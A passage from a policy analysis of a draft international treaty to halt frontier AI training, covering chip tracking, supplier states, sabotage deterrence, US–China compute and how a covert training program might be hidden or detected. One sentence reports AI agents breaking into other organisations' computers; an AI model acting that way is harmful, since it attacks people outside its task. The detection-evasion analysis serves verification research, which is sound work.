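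The draft therefore also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose models, ways to spread training over many small sites, and better AI chips and methods of making them. The technical body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must ban. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research, but work on narrow uses such as drug discovery would remain unrestricted. These restrictions need wide membership more than any other part of the draft, because a banned project may involve only a few people with ordinary hardware, and the local government is best placed to notice them.

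Large collections of chips should be easier to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. Under their timetable, governments would register sites above 10,000 on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the smallest within two years. But another part of the draft requires every government to have found and consolidated all its clusters within 120 days, so many honest governments would probably be in breach on day 121. That would matter little for safety, since small clusters are slow, but it would make cheating harder to tell from poor record-keeping.

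### Where the six months and the couple of years come from

Scher and colleagues want the halt to cover every country because they estimate that a halt by the United States alone would last six months, and that a US–China halt without enforcement elsewhere would "likely" end "in a couple of years."

They cite one source for both, the *AI Trends* page by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and show no calculation. The page charts the scores of the best models from each country over time. The six months presumably came from measuring how long after an American model a Chinese one reached the same score.

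The company's own figure from about the same time was shorter. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025) reports that the American lead had shrunk from more than a year to less than three months. That document is a preliminary draft, and its index averaged seven tests. The company now uses nine tests in its main index and a separate progress index for charts over time. The measured gap depends on the choice of tests and changes whenever either country releases a strong model. This evidence supports little more than a range of three to six months for 2025.

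A lag in test scores also differs from the time a follower needs to catch up with a leader that has stopped. In Gan's model, closing a six-month gap takes a year. But cheaper training would shorten that time for anyone who keeps working during the halt.

The estimate of a couple of years is weaker because it also depends on which country comes third. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a talk on the Artificial Analysis index, names France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates as notable contributors after the two leaders. A rough calculation suggests that two years is at least plausible for such a country. It assumes that the frontier stood at Grok 4's 5×10²⁶ FLOP when the halt began, and that training methods kept improving threefold a year somewhere in the world. After two years, an equally capable model would take about 5.6×10²⁵ FLOP, or 16,000 H100s running for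 100 days. The chips would cost a little under $500 million, which many governments could afford if someone would sell to them.

Both estimates end when the follower reaches the old frontier. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence, so the danger would start to grow then but might still be years away. Both estimates also assume nobody tries to stop the follower. The estimates are good evidence that a halt has to cover every country, but not that every country has to sign.

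### States that stay out, cheat or leave

The draft requires its members to help with, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against outsiders. A country outside the agreement can cause trouble even if it never trains a large model. MIRI points out that monitoring such a country costs money, and that the cost weighs most on small countries with small intelligence services, which gives them a reason not to join either. Companies outside the agreement could sell AI services more cheaply because they would not pay for monitoring. Their competitors would then lobby their own governments to stay out or leave.

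The draft's main tool is to deny outsiders chips. Members would not sell them AI chips or chipmaking machines without special authorisation, and the chips they already own would break or become outdated, typically within a few years. MIRI would add import bans on AI services from outsiders and trade restrictions if those were not enough.

Members would get access to the coalition's computing for approved uses, and poorer members would also get technical help and have some of their costs paid. This reward may be smaller than it looks, because the draft would still let outsiders rent computing in member countries under the same monitoring. A government that only wanted its hospitals and banks to use today's AI could therefore get most of what it needed without signing. Scher and colleagues mention that members could also stop renting to outsiders. This would make membership more valuable, but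 it would also punish countries that had done nothing wrong.

The restrictions on people would apply abroad, so a researcher who moved to a country outside the treaty to do banned work would risk arrest. MIRI wants members to offer former AI developers funded jobs in safer research, so that a rogue state would have to pay more to hire them.

If all this failed, the draft would allow force. Governments would normally try trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before they attacked a project or seized its chips. A member could use force on its own judgment if it had credible evidence, and the Council would review the action afterwards. The other members would promise in advance not to retaliate. The same rules would apply to members that cheated, countries that never joined and countries that left.

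To prevent abuse, the draft rules out annexation and regime change and requires the attacker to explain itself publicly. But the Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. A small country wrongly hit by an American or Chinese strike would have little recourse. Governments that remember how the United States justified invading Iraq will notice this.

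A state leaving the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and spend that year handing over or disabling its chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues say that these conditions go beyond what they readily find in earlier treaties. A government determined to build superintelligence would ignore them, and nobody could dismantle American or Chinese data centres against the owner's will. If either of those countries left, the clause would mostly serve to warn the other.

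### The supplier states

The coalition can deny chips to outsiders only if supplier states such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea cooperate. By the draft's estimates, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and most AI chips come from a type of production line that probably only two or three factories have. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung, together with the American company Micron, dominate high-bandwidth memory. Japan also matters because Tokyo Electron is one of the largest makers of equipment for depositing and etching chip layers, and Advantest is a leading maker of machines that test finished chips. The draft's proposed controls include all three kinds of equipment.

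The coalition needs these countries for what they sell. None of them trains models at the frontier, and few people worry that the Netherlands or Japan would race to superintelligence during a halt. South Korea is the most likely exception, since its government supports domestic models.

A new factory needs equipment from several of these countries, and an AI chip needs both logic and memory, so a halt could survive the loss of one supplier for a while. If the Dutch government let ASML sell to a non-party, the buyer would still need other machines, trained engineers, memory and several years to build a working factory. Other governments would probably notice long before it produced any chips. Taiwan's participation is more urgent because its factories are already running, and a non-party that bought finished chips from it could start training as soon as it had installed them.

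The draft would place heavy obligations on these countries. The technical body would track every new AI chip from the factory to a declared site, and any factory it could not monitor would have to stop making them. The United States and China could cap the number of AI chips the world makes each year. They would also have to approve every sale of chip-making equipment, even between members, because Scher and colleagues worry that a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave. ASML would need permission from both governments to sell a machine to a South Korean factory. The ban on research into better AI chips would also stop much of the work that keeps these companies ahead of their competitors.

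The countries whose industries would lose the most have no seat on the Council. ASML has about 44,000 employees, SK Hynix 47,000 and TSMC 84,000, so their governments have good reason to ask for something in return for signing. The obvious request is a seat, and Scher and colleagues expect that states with "specific leverage over AI development" may get one. But every seat comes with a veto, so if the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan joined the United States and China, five governments would have to agree before the Council could lower a limit or order an inspection. Paying these countries instead might be better, since it would keep the Council small.

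China claims Taiwan as its own territory and would be unlikely to accept it as a signatory. Scher and colleagues point to an existing workaround for nuclear technology. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar arrangement for chip factories seems feasible, though Taiwan's factories are much more important to AI than its reactors were to nuclear weapons.

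### Threats of sabotage instead of a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the best-known case that no treaty of this kind would hold. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They think a moratorium would be ineffective because each side would suspect the other of working in secret and would carry on itself.

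In "Superintelligence Strategy", Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to restrain each other with the threat of sabotage. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other. The response could escalate from spying to covert sabotage, then to cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres. They think AI projects are easy enough to sabotage that rival powers already deter each other this way by default.

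The scheme from Hendrycks and colleagues needs far fewer states than the draft treaty. It depends on a handful of governments that can find a rival's AI project and damage it, which they can do without a signed agreement. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to keep dangerous AI out of the hands of rogue actors, and the supplier states would matter for that.

For sabotage to work, the attacker has to know when to strike. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that any plan to stop AI projects by force assumes outsiders can detect and interrupt some stage of progress early enough to prevent AI smarter than humans. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes the same point against MAIM. Spies and satellites can spot a 100,000-chip data centre under construction, but they may miss a better training method that a small team discovers on a few dozen chips.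 A strike on a data centre would also not destroy the method or any copies of the model stored elsewhere. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* is sceptical too.

Another critique, *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, argues that MAIM does not lead to a Nash equilibrium, where no side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Mutual assured destruction is usually thought to be stable because a country that strikes first gets destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state might gain by racing in secret, or by sabotaging a rival before it has any proof. The essay concludes that this uncertainty makes miscalculation more likely.

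AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* answers that states have strong reasons to threaten sabotage whether or not anyone approves. A state that had superintelligence to itself could develop weapons that give it an overwhelming advantage and might even make its rivals' nuclear weapons useless, so its rivals would act before that happened. This is a good reply to people who object to the threats themselves, but it does not help a government decide whether a particular building in a rival state is worth bombing.

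The draft treaty also relies on threats. Scher and colleagues call deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement", and they spell out the use of force because they think that clarity makes it less likely. But the treaty defines violations more clearly than MAIM, under which each government has to guess when a rival's research has become an aggressive bid for dominance. Under the draft, an undeclared cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents is a violation wherever it is, and inspectors can count the chips at declared clusters. A rival therefore has evidence to act on much earlier, and an innocent country can prove its innocence.

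The draft also answers the charge that a moratorium would be unenforceable, since about half of its articles deal with monitoring and enforcement. The charge is strongest where Council vetoes can block enforcement. If China or the United States refused an inspection, the other would have only its own intelligence and the threat of sabotage, which is roughly the situation Hendrycks and colleagues say the two countries are in now.

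Objections to the draft unrelated to sabotage may be harder to answer. The draft lets most AI chips keep running under supervision, so a state that openly broke the agreement could start training almost at once. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They kept the chips because people want to go on using today's AI, and they rely on monitoring and quick enforcement to make up for the shorter warning time. They say the agreement would probably hold if governments adopted it now, but that this could change if training comes to depend less on large numbers of chips.

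### What governments agreed to in 2026

MIRI expects governments to adopt the draft in stages. In its suggested path, the United States and China first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each starts to track its own chips. They then set up secure channels between senior officials, tell each other about their most dangerous AI systems and give notice of large training runs. They negotiate limits on training and test ways to verify them only after these steps, and other countries join once the limits are in place.

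Governments took several steps on AI in 2026, including the San Francisco Declaration in November, but none of them limits training. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, had 29 members by July. China is the member most clearly able to train frontier models. In September, Finland and Norway called for control of frontier models, but neither country has a frontier developer, and their call does not bind anyone else.

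The agreement between the United States and China comes closest to the draft, because it involves the two governments that would sit on the draft's Council. After Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November. Over the summer, American AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. If one got into a Chinese ministry, American officials could use the channel to explain quickly that nobody had ordered an attack.

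The channel matches one item in the second stage of MIRI's path. It gives neither side a way to count the other's chips, and the United States is the only supplier state taking part. The two governments used different names for the talks. China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, although Beijing also said that it valued Washington's use of the term "superintelligence". A treaty whose first article bans superintelligence would require the two governments to agree on more than this.

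Trump has also been clear that he does not want to slow down. The day after the announcement he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*; Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*). The draft can't start without both members of its Council, and the United States is one of them.

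## The United States and China

The American and Chinese governments would run the draft treaty, and they are also the two best placed to cheat on it. Companies in both countries already have the chips, researchers and electricity for the largest training runs. Poleg sorts the models in a public database by country and finds that the two countries account for nearly all the computing used to train frontier models. Either government could break a halt with existing capacity if it could get hold of it without the other noticing.

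### Chips, electricity and researchers

The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. The consultancy BCG (2026) cites a separate estimate of eight to one.

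Other figures for China's share range from 5% to 15% because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives just over 5% for the end of 2025, but this leaves out smuggled chips and the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. The smuggled chips would add about three points. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gets 11% from the same database by measuring in gigawatts, presumably because Chinese chips use more power for the same work. Epoch AI's estimate of 15% dates from May 2025 and covers only clusters of AI chips. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as lower bounds because information about Chinese computing is patchy.

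| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI computing power added since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| Leading chip designer's output in 2026, in H100-equivalents | Nvidia, 23 million | Huawei, 0.88 million |
| Data-centre capacity of all kinds, end of 2025 | over 50 GW | 31 GW |
| Investment by the largest technology companies, 2025 | over $400 billion | $63 billion |

A state's share of the world's chips matters in a race, but to break a halt it only needs enough for its own training run. China had roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. That is 14 to 20 times as many as xAI used to train Grok 4. One Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000, which on paper could repeat the Grok 4 run in about six months. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as many as Horinger and could do it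 in less than two weeks.

The American and Chinese stocks of AI chips are both growing fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. A government that decided to cheat on a halt in 2028 would have far more computing power to divert than it has now.

Neither country is short of electricity for a single training run. China's 31 GW of data-centre capacity is about 240 times the power used to train Grok 4, although most of it serves ordinary computing. BCG notes that American companies have struggled to build and start up new capacity, but a government could avoid the wait by taking over existing sites. China's own chips need more power. The Horinger site uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent before cooling, compared with about 1.4 kilowatts for a real H100 including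 cooling. A secret Chinese program on Chinese chips would therefore use at least 50% more electricity than one on Nvidia chips for the same amount of computing, and would be somewhat easier to spot.

Researchers are harder to count. BCG ranks the United States first for talent, based on each country's share of the top 2,000 AI researchers and top 300 institutions, and on job titles on LinkedIn. LinkedIn has closed its service in mainland China, so its data probably undercounts Chinese engineers. China leads on research papers, with about a third of the world's most-cited 10%. Judging by the Chinese credits lists, a strong team needs a couple of hundred people, and each country has many times that number.

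### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese models are months behind American ones, although Chinese chips are years behind. The test scores used for the draft treaty's estimates suggested that the gap between models was three to six months in 2025. BCG judged the two countries level on model performance in late 2024, and now describes China as a consistent "fast follower" whose best models have kept up since DeepSeek-R1. The best Chinese model of May 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, cost $1.71 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), compared with $11.25 for GPT-5.5.

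These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, and American companies have withheld some of their strongest, so the real gap may be wider than the measured one. Even so, China has stayed close with about a seventh of the computing power, which suggests that a determined state doesn't need to match American resources to get near the frontier.

Nvidia supplied much of the hardware for this. According to Epoch AI, when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, runs well on Huawei chips, but DeepSeek trained it at least partly on Nvidia's.

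The one claim of a large model trained without foreign chips comes from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, which says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim. If each chip were half as fast as an H100, 50,000 of them could do about 9×10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, about a fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4. So China can probably train large models on its own chips, but nobody has shown that it can reach the frontier with them.

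### What China can make itself

Huawei designs most of China's domestic AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 4.5 million and 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Adjusted for speed, Huawei's 2026 output comes to less than 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% at the upper end of the estimate.

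High-bandwidth memory holds Huawei back the most. The 1.5 million chips break down as follows:

- 750,000 use a slower, cheaper type of memory, which Huawei could buy from Chinese firms;
- 430,000 use foreign memory, from a stockpile that Chinese firms built up before American controls tightened in December 2024 and from smuggling in 2025;
- 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory from the Chinese firms CXMT and XMC;
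- 80,000 use more recently smuggled memory.

Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out in 2026. Many of Huawei's 2025 chips also contained processors from TSMC, and SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, now has to replace those processors. SMIC cannot buy the Dutch extreme-ultraviolet machines, and China probably won't have its own before 2030. SMIC's best mass-production process fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's latest chips.

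Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei relied only on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would make about one million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. With very generous assumptions about new memory factories, it might make 12 to 18 million in 2030. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* is more pessimistic and claims that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. That fits Epoch's figures only if one counts just the Huawei chips that use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, in which case Nvidia's 2026 output is nearly 200 times Huawei's.

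These comparisons all concern a race, in which it matters a great deal that Nvidia makes 26 times as much. Under a halt, Nvidia's output would be under inspection or stopped, and Chinese output should be compared with the size of a training run. The 240,000 chips with Chinese memory amount to about 120,000 H100-equivalents, or one Grok 4 cluster. By 2028, a million a year would be enough for seven to ten such clusters annually.

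Foreign governments cannot stop China from making AI chips by refusing to sell it finished ones. They could slow production, because SMIC prints its chips on older Dutch machines and Huawei still wants foreign memory. But China's supply chain can already make one Grok 4 cluster a year, which is enough to matter to a halt even if it compares badly with Nvidia's.

### Imports and smuggling

In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 does as many operations per second as the H100 but has more memory. Under the rules that followed in January, officials review each application, an outside laboratory tests the chips in the United States, and exports to China cannot exceed half of what Nvidia ships to American customers (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*).

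Washington approved ten Chinese buyers of Nvidia's H200 chips, but Beijing held up deliveries because it wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, found that deliveries were still negligible in July. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each by November.

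Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped. Its interim chief executive announced this on 17 November without giving a reason. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the Trump administration had moved a day earlier to limit chip sales to foreign data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote access.

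About 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. At $30,000 each, Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales for the quarter would cover only 80,000 chips, so either Nvidia sold most of them in other quarters or the reported stock is too high. If the report is right, enough chips for four to six Grok 4 clusters are already on Chinese territory. Only Beijing's import policy keeps them off the mainland, and Beijing could change that policy quickly.

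Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods. One starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or left legitimate channels, and scales up to account for undiscovered cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by the number of chips each is likely to sell.

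The estimate has two weak points. First, two allegations make up about nine tenths of the known cases. Prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Press reports say that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported 136,000 chips, of which Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Neither allegation is proven, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Second, the total depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI assumes about 25%, with a wide range, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

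CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stocks implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS calls these data patchy and likely unreliable. Its central estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000.

### How a government could take over company capacity

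Most of this capacity belongs to companies, so a state program would probably start by taking some of it over. The American government would not have to start with OpenAI or Anthropic, because most AI computing power is used outside the frontier labs (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*). Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, and Google alone has the equivalent of about five million H100s. A government that made a deal with one of these companies could have the equivalent of dozens of clusters the size of Grok 4's.

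Washington has used several tools to influence technology companies in the past two years. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and in August the government bought about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. Neither tool is large enough to produce a secret frontier program, because a 10% stake does not bring control and $200 million buys fewer than 7,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

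Compulsion could work much faster. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise contracts for national defence, which could include renting out computing power. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released a model with strong cyber capabilities, the government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic had to suspend the model for every customer, according to BCG. The order restricted a company rather than requiring it to work for the government, but it shows how quickly officials can act when they see a security problem.

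The United States also has national laboratories that are used to secrecy, and they are acquiring their own AI chips. In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced a machine at Argonne National Laboratory with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, equivalent to more than 200,000 H100s. It would have more computing power than the Grok 4 cluster without relying on any company's data centres, although a private partner is building it and its location is public.

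*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project would depend on foreign supply chains that would take years to bring home. Chip fabrication and packaging are mostly in Taiwan, and parts from China could carry hidden means of surveillance or sabotage. The report treats this dependence as a danger to the United States, but it would also give Beijing more ways to learn about a secret American program, which might reassure anyone who wants a halt.

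The Chinese government already has more influence over its companies than the US government has over American ones. State funds hold large stakes in SMIC, and in 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and a seat on its board. A 2017 law requires organisations to support the country's intelligence work. The government now requires state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips, and it has kept ByteDance from deploying Nvidia chips that Washington had allowed it to buy. If Beijing can stop ByteDance from using chips, it can presumably tell the company whom to share them with. Chinese developers' commercial income gives them little independence from the state. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

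China also plans computing capacity nationally. In 2023 it had 14 national supercomputing centres and 633 large data centres. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes a project to bring the country's capacity to 300 exaflops in 2025, measured in 32-bit operations. That equals about 4.5 million H100s, more than twice the number China likely has. The target is presumably this high because officials count many kinds of computer, so outsiders can't rely on such figures to work out how many AI chips the state controls.

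### How many chips could stay hidden

Under a halt, a covert program could use hidden chips or misuse chips that inspectors know about. The best-known guess about hidden chips, by a MIRI researcher, is 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. In 100 days, those chips could perform between 3.5×10²⁵ and 1.7×10²⁷ FLOP, or from 7% of Grok 4's training compute to three and a half times that compute. Whether a covert program could pass the frontier therefore depends on where in that range the true number falls.

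The researcher did not derive the range from data. Nobody has published a proper estimate of how many chips would escape a halt, but the smuggling estimates are some evidence, because they cover chips that a rival government has already lost track of.

| Estimate | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI researcher, low end | 10,000 | 3.5×10²⁵ |
| CNAS, chips on sale online in December 2024 | 100,000 | 3.5×10²⁶ |
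| Epoch AI, smuggled by the end of 2025, low end | 290,000 | 1.0×10²⁷ |
| MIRI researcher, high end | 500,000 | 1.7×10²⁷ |
| Epoch AI, median | 660,000 | 2.3×10²⁷ |
| Epoch AI, high end | 1.6 million | 5.5×10²⁷ |

The estimates make different assumptions about inspectors' access. The MIRI researcher assumes that the halt is in force and governments have already searched for chips using inspectors, satellites and supplier records. Some owners would have hidden their chips beforehand, and others might pool modified gaming chips. Epoch AI counts chips that entered China against American law, when American inspectors could not look for them there. Many of these are probably in ordinary commercial data centres, where inspectors would find them on the first visit.

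The smuggling figures therefore overestimate what would stay hidden, but they suggest that the lower half of the MIRI range is optimistic for China. Its government could start with several hundred thousand chips missing from American sales records and a large stock of Huawei chips that were never in those records. If it left a tenth of Huawei's 2026 output off its declaration, it would hide 88,000 H100-equivalents. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk complains that the American government lacks the customer records to know how China uses its computing power, but hopes that a better secret estimate exists.

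China would have as much trouble checking the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If 72% of that is American, 1% of the American stock is about 120,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the size of the Grok 4 cluster. Chinese inspectors could account for 99% of American chips and still miss enough for a training run on a cluster that size. China's stock is smaller, so 5% to 7% of it would have to go missing to allow the same run. Much of the American stock also consists of chips that Google designs and mostly uses in its own data centres, which leaves fewer sales for an outsider to trace.

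The number of hidden chips should fall as chips break, provided that nobody can replace them. China is more likely to be able to replace them because it has its own chipmakers.

### What would reveal a covert program

Purchase records can show that chips are missing even when nobody knows where they went. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Reporters found the Megaspeed shortfall in a similar way, by comparing imports with the chips on site. Such records work well for chips that cross a border and belong to a foreign seller. They are of little use for tracking chips that Huawei makes and uses in China, or for learning what anyone does with the chips.

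Power use can reveal a large site, but not a large number of chips spread across many sites. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 10,000 H100s need about 14 MW and 500,000 need 700 MW. A single 700 MW site would be hard to miss, but the same load spread across China would go unnoticed because it is only about 2% of the country's 31 GW of data-centre capacity. Meters at each known data centre would show how hard the chips are working, though a busy data centre might be serving ordinary customers.

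Satellite images show new construction well. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses seven high-resolution images to date the Inner Mongolia site building by building. Land clearing began in October 2023. By June 2025 analysts judged the first building operational because it was complete and its cooling fans were moving. Two more buildings followed in May and August 2026. Analysts could also tell that one zone of the campus lacked the cooling that AI chips need. A hostile government would have had 20 months of warning before the first chips ran.

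Horinger was not a secret, though, since officials held a ceremony when work began, and the chip count depends partly on published figures and local announcements. Satellites also give much less warning when a program moves into an existing building, and they cannot show what the chips inside are computing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

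Baker and colleagues describe six such methods. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. Together these could show whether known chips are being used as their owner claims. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. These matter most for undeclared chips, because inspectors cannot tap the network traffic of a chip they have not found. Baker and colleagues think that the methods that rely on people could be ready soon, but that a determined state could probably get around the technical ones until researchers make much more progress.

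Inspectors could start work without any new technology. Scher and Thiergart suggest that they visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They also propose that new chips could report their location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers around the world, but today's chips may not be secure enough for this. Inspectors can only visit places they know about or suspect. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, and the inspected country has no right to refuse, but Scher points out that no member has ever demanded one. Demanding an inspection amounts to an accusation, and a government needs strong suspicion before it accuses China or the United States.

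People who know about a program may be the best source of that suspicion. Scher suggests rewarding them as the American financial regulator does, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. He would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Leaders could order staff to report violations, as the CIA's director did in 1973 when he told every employee to report activities outside the agency's charter. Intelligence services could watch for unusual hiring, and inspectors could interview researchers directly.

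This approach suits AI because the relevant group is small. The MIRI researcher guesses that algorithmic progress would fall to about a third of its current rate if the top 500 people stopped work, and inspectors could keep track of 500 people. But Baker and colleagues warn that whistleblowing depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. A Chinese engineer whose family lives in China takes a much greater risk by speaking out than an American engineer who can turn to a lawyer or a newspaper. If AI systems do most of the research, far fewer people may be able to speak out at all.

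Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programs, because only the chips and data centres leave much physical trace and research needs relatively few chips. The extra chips needed to test ideas at scale would still make a serious program more visible than a few people with good ideas.

### Would a large program be found in time?

Published estimates of how long detection would take are scarce. In an online discussion of Plan A, the proposed US–China deal, one participant put the chance that spies would uncover a covert project at over 70%, assuming governments had already dismantled the chip supply chain. The participant also doubted that anyone except the United States and China could attempt a project with 100,000 hidden chips. Another thought full confidence that no such project existed would come only by 2040, after improvements in lie detection and in checking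 what chips do. Both estimates are opinions about a hypothetical world in which the great powers are badly frightened of AI.

The smuggling cases give a rough estimate of how many hidden chips a covert program would need. Megaspeed started in 2023, and the shortfall in its chips became public around the end of 2025, so discovery took about two years. In that time, about 20,000 hidden H100s could do a training run the size of Grok 4's. If the largest runs of mid-2026 were five times as big, as the growth trend suggests, matching one would take about 100,000. Both numbers fall within the MIRI researcher's range. Treaty inspectors should find hidden chips faster than journalists do, and a program also needs chips for experiments, so the real requirement is higher. Better training methods would lower it.

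The companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expresses confidence that states could find any site big enough for a 100,000-chip run. This is convincing for new construction because a research institute tracked a smaller site using purchased images. The argument is weaker for training spread over many sites, which is partly why Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* praises the rest of the draft treaty's plan but concedes that the treaty did not adequately address distributed training.

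Intelligence services can probably locate sites with 10,000 chips, according to Scher and colleagues, so a state hiding 100,000 chips would have to spread them across more than ten smaller sites. Each additional site would involve more builders and technicians who might talk, and more electricity bills that might expose the program.

Known chips may be a bigger danger than secret ones. A halt that lets data centres go on running today's models would leave millions of chips working, and a government could use some of them for banned training and hide it behind a plausible customer. Satellites and chip counts would not detect this, because every chip would be where the government said it was. The technical layers meant to catch it aren't ready. Until they are, inspectors would need to be inside the data centres, or the owners would have to switch the chips off, which is easy to check but expensive.

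One proposal for dealing with the uncertainty is for the treaty body to run its own closely supervised program, with about as many chips as a covert project might have, to learn what such a project could achieve. The MIRI researcher who discusses the idea has mixed feelings about it. Governments might learn how worried to be, but the treaty body would have to do the dangerous research itself.

Chip production is harder to monitor in China than in Taiwan. The treaty body can count Taiwanese chips as they leave the factory, and the great powers can press the government in Taipei to cooperate. Scher and colleagues would monitor Chinese factories the same way, but that requires cooperation from the government under suspicion. If Beijing refused, other states could withhold chipmaking machines and memory. This would hurt China, which Epoch AI estimates is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in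 chip supply as the United States. But the pressure would get inspectors into SMIC and CXMT only if Beijing decided that refusing was doing China too much harm.

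## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

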